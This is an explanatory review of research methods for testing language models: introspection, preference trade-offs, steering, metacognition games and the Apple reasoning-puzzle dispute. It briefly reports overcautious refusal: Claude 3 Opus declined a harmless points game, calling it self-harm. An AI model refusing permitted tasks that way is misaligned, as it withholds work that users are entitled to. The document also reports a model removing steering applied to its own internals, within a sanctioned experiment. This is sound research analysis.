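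Li Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", some of which described unethical acts. They sorted the sentences into two groups using a simple classifier fitted to the model's hidden states. They then showed the model sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. It did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its hidden states. But the groups largely matched the ethical and unethical sentences, so the model could have succeeded by judging from the text whether each sentence described an unethical act.

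Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the classifier. The new groups no longer had anything to do with ethics, but they still depended on the hidden states, so a model that could inspect those states might learn the groups. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

Ji-An and colleagues had also made labels without using ethics, from the main direction in which the hidden states varied. Singh and colleagues built an input-only baseline for these labels, a simple predictor that uses only the surface of the input. Its input was the average of the model's initial word vectors, before any layer had combined the words. With the same number of examples, the baseline did as well as the model or better.

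An experiment on conflicting facts gave the same result. A prompt might include the claim that Fiat makes the Infiniti QX, when the model has learned that Nissan does. The labels reflected how strongly the model's hidden states encoded each answer. Predictors given only two names from each question matched or beat the models. For one set of labels, Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and the better predictor scored 57%. The comparison is uneven, because the predictors learned from 450 examples and the models from 30.

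An input-only baseline shows that a model can pass a test without introspection, but not how the tested model passed it. Failure on shuffled labels also doesn't prove that the model cannot introspect, because groups based on random labels may depend on faint, noisy differences between hidden states. Those differences would be hard to learn even for a model with some access to them.

A better design asks questions that a model can't answer from the input alone. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between items such as flats using randomly drawn weights for five attributes. The training examples contained only the choices, not the weights. When they asked the model in a separate conversation how heavily it weighed each attribute, its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Models without this training could not guess the weights. But the trained model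 may have stored a fact about its preferences rather than observed itself choosing. Other researchers avoid self-reports and test a model's confidence through games.

### Injected thoughts

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly in 2025 by changing the hidden states of Claude models. On some trials but not others, Lindsey added numbers that represent a concept. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. Some models reported an injection on a fair share of the trials that had one and rarely on the trials that didn't.

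A model could do this by detecting the injection or by detecting that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added a third condition to separate these explanations. They didn't change the hidden states but put instructions in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept.

| Trial | Did someone inject a thought? | Is the model's state unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | No | No |
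| Thought injected | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt pushes the model toward a concept | No | Probably |

The two questions have the same answer in each of the first two rows. Those were Lindsey's only conditions, so no number of trials could have shown which question the model was answering.

Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's models, so they used five open ones. Four often reported an injection on prompt-only trials. Gemma 3 27B reported one on 48.5% of prompt-only trials, but on only 10.9% of trials with a real injection. The fifth model, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported an injection in any condition.

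Those models could choose only between "injected" and "not injected", and neither describes a prompt full of obsessive instructions very well. A fairer version added "prompt manipulation" as a third option, but the models still couldn't reliably tell the two interventions apart. Llama-3.1-70B came closest with one wording of the question. It reported an injection on 40% of injected trials and 17% of prompt-only ones, so its answers carried some information, but it called another 38% of the injected trials prompt manipulation.

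A model that passed this three-way test still might not be introspecting. The obsessive instructions are visible in the prompt, so the model could answer "prompt manipulation" when it reads them and "injection" when something is unusual without them. Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule could produce "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state get too large. Such a rule could be very accurate even if the model doesn't represent its own state as a state. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the model also uses the signal for other purposes, such as deciding how cautiously to answer, and looking for a separate monitoring process inside it.

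### Deciding whether a difference is real

Once the conditions match, the analysis should use the matching. Suppose a model answers 100 stories in an original and an altered version and gets 80 and 70 right. If the analysis treats these as two unrelated sets of stories, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 12 points, so there may be no gap at all. A paired comparison looks at each story's two results:

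| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 66 | 14 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 16 |

The gap depends only on the 18 stories whose results differed between the two versions. Results got worse on 14 of them and better on four. Pairing removes the variation caused by some stories being harder than others in both versions, so the margin of error is now about 8 points and the gap is probably real.

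Each story needs several wordings, with the same set used in every condition, so that an accident of wording or format is less likely to be mistaken for a real effect. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites studies in which trivial changes of format shifted accuracy by as much as 76 points. In another study, changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences. Ullman had to correct an early result after finding that an accidental double space had changed GPT-3.5's preferred answer.

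Sampling the same item many times doesn't replace having many items. If a test has k items and m answers to each, the standard error of the average score is

√(V_items/k + V_answers/(km)),

where V_items is the variance in accuracy between items and V_answers is the average variance between answers to the same item. More answers per item reduce only the second term. Pi and colleagues had 14 stories and 20 answers to each, or 280 answers per condition. For GPT-4's 20% on the transparent container, the standard error would be 2.4 points if all 280 answers were independent. If GPT-4 always gave the same answer to the same story, it would be about 11 points, because there would really be only 14 results.

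Pi and colleagues accounted for differences in difficulty between stories but assumed that each edit had the same effect on every story. Trott and colleagues also allowed the effect of the character's knowledge to vary between stories, which makes it safer to generalize to stories outside the test. They corrected for testing 41 models too, because a 5% threshold would produce about two false positives even if no model were sensitive to what the character knew.

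The human results in that study came from 613 people who each completed one passage. Six hundred answers from GPT-4 would resemble one person answering 600 times, because they all come from the same weights. They could give a precise estimate of how GPT-4 behaves on those passages, but not of how language models behave in general. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) also argues against replacing human participants with models. Conclusions about models in general depend on the number of different models tested, and even 41 models from five families amount to fewer than 41 independent cases, since many of them share most of their training.

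## Using choices instead of self-reports to test preferences and self-knowledge

When a language model writes "I enjoy puzzles" or "I'm not certain about this", it may be reporting something about itself or imitating the many descriptions of inner life in its training text. Even in the introspection experiments based on hidden states, simple predictors that used only the input text often did as well as the models.

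Later training makes self-reports even weaker evidence. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tried a questionnaire on well-being and found that most commercial models refused to answer it, in up to 80–100% of attempts. They attribute this to training that discourages models from claiming feelings. They argue that if a developer rewards a model for denying that it has feelings, the denial is no evidence that it lacks them. Likewise, a claim of suffering that a model was trained to make would be no evidence that it suffers.

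Four models would answer the questionnaire, three of them versions of Claude. It has 42 statements about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life, and total scores can range from 42 to 294. Claude Opus 4 averaged 178, but 204 when the prompt also asked it to put its answer in a code block. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 210 to 253 when it first had to rate a fictional conversation on a park bench. Scores varied much less across repeated runs of the same prompt, with standard deviations of about 4 to 8 points. Each model's answers under a given prompt were also consistent with one another, even though it responded to every statement in a separate conversation. The questionnaire therefore did not measure a stable fact about the model, because the scores were stable only when the prompt stayed the same.

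An alternative is to ignore what the model writes about itself and give it a game in which only its choice counts.

### One point or some pain

Biologists use such tests on animals, which can't report their preferences. In one experiment, hermit crabs received electric shocks inside their shells. On average, they abandoned a poor shell at 15 volts but a good one only at 17.7 volts. This suggests that the crabs were weighing the shock against the value of the shell, rather than reacting only by reflex.

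Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted this idea for nine language models. The prompt tells the model to get as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and to reply with a single digit. It also attaches "a momentary feeling of pain" to the highest-scoring choice. On one trial, the options are:

| Choice | Points | Stated consequence |
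|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 2 | None |
| 3 | 3 | Pain of 4 on a scale where 10 is the worst imaginable |

Choosing 3 follows the instruction, while choosing 2 gives up one point to avoid the pain. Choosing 1 makes no sense, because 2 is also painless and earns more. When the prompt didn't mention pain, all nine models chose 3 in all 50 runs, so they could play the game. The researchers then varied the pain from 1 to 10, with 50 runs at each level. This table shows how often five of the models still chose 3:

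| Model | Pain 1 | Pain 3 | Pain 4 | Pain 6 | Pain 8 | Pain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 40% | 22% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Command R+ | 98% | 98% | 100% | 24% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Keeling and colleagues summarised each model's behaviour with a curve:

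p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here p is the probability of choosing 3, x is the level of pain, and a and b are fitted to the choices. The model switches from seeking points to avoiding pain at x = −a/b, where p is one half. The value of b shows how sharply it switches. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, b was −2.79, so each extra level of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by about 0.06. For Llama 3.1 405B, each extra level multiplied them by 0.42.

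Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ behaved roughly like the crabs. They accepted mild pain, but not severe pain, for a point. Gemini 1.5 Pro made no trade-off. Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training made it avoid anything harmful, which could hide a more graded response.

The results were less consistent when the prompt described the pain in words. GPT-4o accepted a pain of 1 out of 10 in 96% of runs but avoided "extremely mild" pain in 90%. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but almost always accepted "excruciating" pain. Llama 3.1 405B took the three points every time, even for excruciating pain. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 38 of 50 runs with "extremely intense" pain, sometimes explaining that it would not encourage self-harm. It refused in only four runs with "excruciating" pain. The study counted such refusals as deviations from maximising points, although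 they look more like a safety rule than a trade-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most consistent, and switched at "moderate" pain.

In a second experiment, choice 2 came with pleasure instead of pain. GPT-4o gave up the point more often as the pleasure grew, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro always took the three points. Seven of the nine models avoided pain more than they sought pleasure. Keeling and colleagues speculate that this may reflect a Western suspicion of pleasure in the training text, which would be a kind of pattern matching.

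The game removes the model's description of its feelings, but the words "pain" and "pleasure" are still in the prompt. A model that has read many stories about people avoiding pain could predict that a player would give up a point to escape it. Three conclusions are therefore possible, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

- The model's choice is sensitive to the description of the outcome.
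- An internal variable that represents how good or bad the outcome is drives the choice.
- The model feels something.

Keeling and colleagues establish the first for most of their models, at least in the wordings they used. They also take the graded choices as evidence that some models represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether such a representation drives the choice.

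### Looking for the variable

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, gave the same game to Gemma-2-9B, a model whose internal workings anyone can examine. These are its choices, leaving out the few unclear answers:

| Version | Chose 1 | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Pain on 3, level as a number | 4 | 494 | 0 |
| Pain on 3, level in words | 4 | 393 | 2 |
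| Pleasure on 2, level as a number | 7 | 486 | 4 |
| Pleasure on 2, level in words | 2 | 1 | 397 |

Gemma avoided pain almost regardless of its intensity, so it wasn't trading pain against points as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Its pleasure results are even harder to explain as a preference. Gemma nearly always gave up a point for pleasure rated with a number, even a 1 out of 10, but almost never for pleasure described in words, even "exhilarating" pleasure. If a model were choosing by how good the outcome would be, its choices should not depend so heavily on how the prompt expresses the intensity.

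Bianco and Shiller then checked whether Gemma's hidden states distinguished pain from pleasure. A simple classifier separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly from the first one or two layers. A baseline that only counted the words in the prompt scored 0.741, on a measure where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

The researchers conclude that much of the signal comes from surface wording, and that perfect separation in the early layers doesn't prove the model has a variable for pain independent of the words. The case for such a variable is probably even weaker than those scores suggest. One set of prompts contains the word "pain" and the other "pleasure", so a properly fitted word count should separate them perfectly. The word-count baseline instead scored 0.259, worse than guessing, before the researchers reversed its labels, which suggests a problem with how they fitted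 or scored it. They also tested the classifiers on the same prompts they used to fit them. The intensity of the pain was also readable, but the prompt states it outright.

An intervention is a better test, because a model can contain information that it never uses. Bianco and Shiller took the difference between the average hidden states for pleasure and pain prompts and added it to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, a technique called steering. They measured the effect on

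margin = score for "2" − score for "3",

where the scores are the numbers a model converts into probabilities. The average margin was 1.25 without steering, which corresponds to a 78% chance of choosing 2 over 3. The strongest push toward pleasure raised that chance to 90%, and the strongest push toward pain lowered it to 42%. At the most sensitive place they found, the range was 28% to 96%.

The direction can influence the choice, but there is little evidence that the model normally uses it. Small pushes had almost no effect, and very large ones can put a model into states that never occur in ordinary use. At one layer, the effect reversed. Bianco and Shiller checked that their method worked by pushing along a direction that favours "2" by construction, which moved the margin about 50 times as far. But they didn't try equally strong pushes in random directions, which might also have shifted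 the choice.

Bianco and Shiller also removed the direction. If Gemma relied on it, the choice should have changed substantially, but the chance of choosing 2 fell only from 78% to about 75%. Replacing the whole hidden state at that point with an average one for pain or pleasure had no effect. They suggest that the relevant information is spread over many components. That is plausible, particularly since they examined only the first 16 of 42 layers, but the results would look much the same if the direction played little part in the decision.

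### Keeping the words identical

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, removed the words "pain" and "pleasure" altogether. Their models choose between two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. A model first "visits" each zone six times and, without steering, writes a few sentences about its experience there. On average, the text is equally pleasant for both zones.

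The researchers then have the model process this text again while they steer its hidden states during the passages about one of the zones. They find the steering direction by comparing passages about states like contentment and relief with passages about states like distress and dread. They then switch the steering off and ask the model to choose a zone. The model stores results from text it has already processed in a key-value cache and uses them to produce later words. The visible text is the same in every condition, so the steering can affect the choice only through the cache.

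If S is the steered zone and U the other one, the model's preference is

m = log p(S) − log p(U),

and the effect of the hidden state is m with steering minus m without it. In five of seven models, positive steering reliably made the model more likely to choose the zone and negative steering less likely, in proportion to its strength. Random directions had much smaller effects. The results were not robust for Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

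This is much better evidence for an internal variable than the Gemma-2-9B results. It rules out the explanation that the models only respond to emotional words in the text, but not that they rely on learned associations with those words, because the steering direction comes from emotional passages. Steering could work like an invisible label marking a zone as pleasant.

One of Berg and Kaiser's checks supports that reading. When the passages described another person's visit, the effect was about the same size. Steering also changed the models' predictions about which zone a third person would choose, even though that person had never been to either. The models seem to have stored the steered state as a fact about the zone that applies to anyone choosing, rather than as a memory of how they had felt there.

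Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of the model OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training. The effect was nearly absent after pretraining and still small after the model had learned to imitate example answers. It appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In this model, then, pretraining on human text was not enough to produce the effect.

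### Passing a question to a teammate

A model's confidence is easier to test than its preferences, because researchers can check which questions it gets right. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted experiments in which animals can skip a trial when unsure. In the Delegate Game, the model either answers a difficult question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximize the team's score. Before the game, the model sees how the teammate did on similar questions. If it can sense its own uncertainty, it should answer the questions it knows and delegate the rest.

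Ackerman had already recorded which questions each model got right. A model could tend to delegate the questions it had got wrong without having self-knowledge, because some questions look hard to anyone. The analysis therefore controlled for visible signs of difficulty, including the subject, the length of the question and its share of characters that aren't letters. For one set of questions, it also controlled for human ratings of difficulty. Where possible, Ackerman also asked the model what share of college-educated people would know the answer and controlled for its estimate.

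The result is a partial correlation, which measures how closely past correctness and delegation are related after accounting for those other factors. It was statistically significant for many models, and newer models generally did better, but the highest value across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. Squaring this gives 0.09, so past correctness explained at most about 9% of the remaining variation in delegation.

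That figure probably understates how well the models can detect their own confidence, because a model may be confident and wrong. Ackerman also measured how widely each model had spread its probabilities over the answer options in the earlier test. This spread predicted delegation better, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Some models, particularly OpenAI's, also tended to answer for themselves even when the teammate was better. This tendency lowers the correlation but doesn't show that they can't detect their own confidence.

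The models also relied on how difficult a question looked. Nearly 30% of the visible features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions on which the models did better than usual. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were relatively good at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

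### Avoiding an answer it can't see

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Researchers repeat a question from the earlier test, tell the model that its previous answer was wrong and ask for a different one, without showing it the previous answer. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out how it would have answered.

Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman needed a baseline. In the neutral version, the prompt says "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." If c is the share of answers that change in the game and n the share that change in the neutral version, the score is

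(c − n) / (1 − n).

Suppose a model changes 40% of its answers in the game and 10% in the neutral version. Its score is 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33. A score of 1 would mean it always avoided its earlier answer. Many models scored above zero, but the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

A model could also raise its score without anticipating anything, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Each of these strategies would show in the model's choices. For instance, a model that picks implausible options should not tend to switch to the option it had ranked second in the earlier test. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that none of these strategies could explain on either multiple-choice set.

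Another possible explanation is that a model told its answer was wrong infers that the question is tricky and rejects the most obvious option. It could do this equally well no matter who gave the wrong answer, so a third version of the prompt would test this explanation by attributing the wrong answer to another player. If the model avoided its own earlier answer just as often in that version, its success in the original game would not require special knowledge of itself.

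The models were also more likely to change an answer when they had been unsure of it. This is odd if they were anticipating their answers, because an answer the model is sure of should be the easiest to predict and avoid. Ackerman takes this as a sign that models simulate themselves differently than people do. Answers the model is sure of may also be harder to suppress, much as the habit of adding in base 10 can interfere with adding in base 9.

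### Stated topics and chosen rooms

Researchers have no correct answers to check a model's preferences against, so they look for agreement between different measures. Tagliabue and Dung gave models the questionnaire and also compared what three Claude models said they would like to talk about with what those models chose to read.

The researchers first asked each model for its favourite topics, 100 times with each of three prompts. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet talked more about AI and creativity. The researchers then built a virtual house with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had programming problems, repetitive tasks and insulting criticism. The model toured the rooms and was then free to move around and read.

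In some sessions, after the model had read four letters, the rooms began to charge for entry. The favourite room cost 20 coins and the room of criticism only 2. In others, the rooms paid the model instead, with 2 coins for the favourite and 20 for the criticism. This table shows the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room, over ten sessions per condition:

| Model | Free choice | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
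|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

A model with no preference would do about 25% of its reading in each room. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had said they preferred, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not, although it had named its preferred topics just as readily. Asking the models about their preferences could not have revealed this difference.

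The effect of prices is harder to interpret. Sonnet 4 lost nearly all of its preference when the favourite room became expensive, while Opus 4 kept much of it. But the prompt gave no use for the coins, and Opus 4 usually finished with more than 60% of its original 200. The table also counts the four letters each model read before it learned about the prices. Most sessions with charges had only 8 to 27 letters, so those four can make a preference look less sensitive to price than it was. Rewards had a clearer effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went in and out of the criticism room to collect coins, and read an average of 5.8 letters of criticism and 2.3 on its favourite topics.

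If a model's choices match what it says, its tendencies extend beyond one kind of question, but the match doesn't show where those tendencies come from. Training that makes a model write about consciousness could also make it pick letters about consciousness, so the two measures are not fully independent.

The same problem affects a much larger study, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), which covers 56 models, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers compared what models reported feeling with their choices between experiences and between states of the world, and with their decisions to end conversations. The measures agreed more closely in larger models. Insults and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules lowered its "functional wellbeing", while kindness and creative work raised it. Models also tended to end bad conversations when they could.

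The Center for AI Safety takes the growing agreement between measures as evidence of a real and increasingly coherent property, though not necessarily a conscious one. That is reasonable, since mimicry on each measure separately would be unlikely to produce such agreement. But a larger model may also have learned a more coherent picture of how a person, or a well-mannered assistant, would react to insults. Its reports, choices and decisions to leave would then agree because they were all based on that picture.

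### From an internal variable to a feeling

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes stricter tests for deciding when a model has a state like this. Several measures of the state should agree, and the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. If researchers have trained a model to shift the state, the trained model should also still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history. This last test keeps the visible text fixed, as Berg and Kaiser did, so differences in wording can't explain the result.

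A state could pass all these tests without being felt. A thermostat has an internal variable that drives its behaviour, and few people think it feels cold. Scientists infer feeling in animals partly from anatomy. A rat that gives up food to avoid pain has a midbrain and a cortex, as people do, so the same behaviour plausibly has the same cause. Keeling and colleagues point out that this inference is weaker for crabs and bees, and weaker still for language models, which have no nervous system. A model's behaviour, unlike a crab's, also has a second possible explanation in its training on human text.

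Another of Berg and Kaiser's experiments produced the result closest to an animal trying to escape pain. They told OLMo-2-32B that they were making an "adjustment" to its internals, without saying what it did, and gave the model tools to apply or remove adjustments. The model regularly removed negative steering, more often when the steering was stronger, and removed random steering significantly less often. But it did not tend to give itself positive steering.

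Neither the prompt nor the tools described the adjustment as unpleasant, so the model wasn't following a description of pain. But it had written some text under the adjustment before it decided, and negative steering tends to make a model's writing gloomier. The model could have been reacting to its own words, or removing something that seemed to make its work worse, as a helpful assistant should. Keeping that text the same while varying the steering, as in the experiment with the zones, would separate these explanations from a response to the hidden state. Even a clear response to the hidden state would not show whether the model felt anything.

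## Why failure on a controlled test may not show inability

A model may fail a controlled test because it lacks the ability being tested or because something else in the test interferes. Many failures in earlier experiments had more than one explanation. For example, GPT-4 got most base-9 sums wrong but did far better after 16 worked examples.

A calculation with made-up figures shows how much this matters. Suppose again that rule-following and recall are equally likely explanations for a model's success on ordinary Welsh puzzles. On a respelled puzzle, recall fails with probability 0.8 and rule-following with probability 0.1. If the model fails, the probability that it follows the rules is

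(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11.

That is fairly strong evidence against rule-following. But suppose the new spelling also makes the rules harder to follow, so that rule-following fails with probability 0.5. After a failure, the probability is now

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.38.

The same failure is now weak evidence of inability. A success loses less of its value as evidence, because it would still raise the probability to 0.71, compared with 0.82 under the easier disguise.

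Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. Even with the harder disguise, ten failures in a row would lower the probability that the model has the ability from 0.5 to about 0.01 if the failures were independent. But if one obstacle caused all ten, such as a limit on answer length, they provide little more evidence than a single failure.

### Demands that hide an ability

Psychologists who study children know this problem well. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. A test that required them to speak would wrongly suggest that they knew no words. In such a test, speaking is a task demand, meaning a difficulty separate from understanding the word.

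In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether auxiliary task demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. To test grammar, they used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding version, they prompted the model to say which sentence was more correct by answering 1 or 2. In the easier version, they only checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability.

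Models generally did better in the easier version. Some scored close to 50% when asked directly, which is no better than guessing. Hu and Frank found a similar gap when they compared writing an answer with choosing one, for example on the question of what a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more. (The coat costs $1.50, not $3.)

The gap tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested, the exception being trick questions like the one about the coat. One model was also tested at ten points during its training, and the easier tests revealed its abilities earlier.

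A model can score higher when choosing between two answers than when writing its own, even if it has no hidden ability, because a guess is right half the time with two options but almost never with a free answer. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% in both versions.

These models are now obsolete, and the leading models of 2026 are unlikely to have difficulty answering "1" or "2". But a much heavier demand, such as writing out thousands of moves without a mistake, could make even a strong model fail a test of an ability it has.

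### Four puzzles and a collapse

A public dispute in 2025 centred on whether failure on such a test shows inability. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. The researchers worked at Apple, and several had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. They chose puzzles they could make larger without changing the rules, and wrote programs to check every move.

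In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the other N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves.

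In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The table shows all four puzzles and roughly where the models' accuracy fell to almost zero.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Size at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg | 2^N − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line | (N + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
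| River Crossing | Get N pairs across a river | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into one stack | Grows roughly in line with N | 30 blocks or fewer |

The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and each made 25 attempts at each size. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. Near the point of collapse, the models began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Petty and colleagues had seen a similar decline when models checked long strings against a grammar. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

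### Impossible puzzles and long answers

The most widely shared reply to the Apple study, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was partly a joke. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Lawsen later called the reply a joke filled with errors and was surprised that so many people took it seriously. But the reply also identified real problems with the study, as Kellogg (2025) pointed out in *Bluesky Thread*.

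The best objection concerned River Crossing. A boat for k people can get N pairs across only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people for all the larger puzzles, so puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, and the checking program marked every answer to them as a failure. A model would fail these puzzles with probability 1 whether it followed rules or relied on recall, so a failure leaves the probability in the calculation above at 0.5 and is not evidence for either.

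Lawsen went further and wrote that the models scored zero for correctly recognising that these puzzles were impossible. There is little evidence that the models recognised this. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, found that o4-mini, working without tools, sometimes also called solvable River Crossing puzzles "logically impossible". A model that gives this answer to an unsolvable puzzle may simply have failed to find a solution.

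Lawsen's objection about length is only partly right. A tower of 13 disks needs 8,191 moves. At about ten tokens a move, the answer takes roughly 82,000 tokens, which is more than the models could write. Failures at that size therefore don't show whether the models can solve the puzzle. But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the token limit therefore can't explain the overall pattern of failures.

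The first version of Lawsen's reply assumed that a model writes out its whole list of moves again after every move, which takes about 5 × (2^N)² tokens for N disks. Seven disks would then take about 82,000 tokens, so models would reach the token limit almost exactly where they collapsed. Commenters pointed out that models don't work this way, and the revised version accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit.

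The revised version argues instead that models choose to stop early. It quotes one that cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some incomplete answers, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50. A model that was only shortening its answer would leave out moves at the end, not make an illegal one near the start, unless it had also become less careful.

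In a later version of their study, Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers of more than 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs. They described the problem with the crossings as a shift in the puzzle's dynamics, which understates it, since those crossings were unsolvable. But they were right that most of the collapses had occurred at smaller sizes, where the puzzles were solvable and the answers fit within the models' output limit.

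Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. Asking for a program removes the need for a long answer but makes recall easier, because this program is a standard textbook example. Writing a procedure is also a different ability from carrying it out.

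Lawrence Chan of the AI evaluation organisation METR, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a model without the tools that ordinary chatbots already have. That is a good question for someone deciding whether to use a model. But Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether the models could carry out the steps themselves, and having a model write a program wouldn't test that.

### Small mistakes over many moves

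A model can also fail a long puzzle because it occasionally slips while following the right method. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all m moves right is p^m. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model with p = 0.9999 would solve a 13-disk tower only 44% of the time. They criticise the Apple study for not comparing its results with such a baseline.

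The baseline is easy to work out for DeepSeek-R1, which solved the eight-disk tower in 18.2% of attempts. A success rate of 18.2% over 255 moves corresponds to p = 0.9933, or about one mistake every 150 moves. A model with the same error rate at every size would have these results:

| Disks | Moves | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
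| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Accuracy appears to collapse at eight or nine disks, although the model is no worse at any single move. A sharp drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped using its method or never had one.

A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, however, because it would put the first mistake at about the same point in any large tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Something other than bad luck seems to have made it less reliable on the larger tower.

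Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out chance errors by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable token instead of choosing partly at random. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks. But each number of disks has only one starting position, and at temperature zero a model should give nearly the same answer every time. The test therefore amounts to about one attempt per size, and a model that succeeds 18% of the time will usually fail a single attempt.

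Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt, and accuracy hardly changed. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the difficulty was in carrying out the steps, since the models probably knew the method already. They repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, but the method they supplied was to try every possible move and back up from dead ends. Searching this way can take far more steps than the solution itself, so a failure there is weak evidence that a model can't follow instructions.

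### Retesting the puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) shortened each answer by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time. Each new request started from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials for each Tower of Hanoi size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. They conclude that output length was not the only cause of failure and that the models also have trouble with the reasoning.

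The experiment counts against the simplest version of the length objection. But the risk of failure still accumulates across requests, because a single wrong move in 255 ends the attempt. The new format also requires the model to work out where it is in the solution each time. A better test would start every request from a correct position and report how often the next few moves were right.

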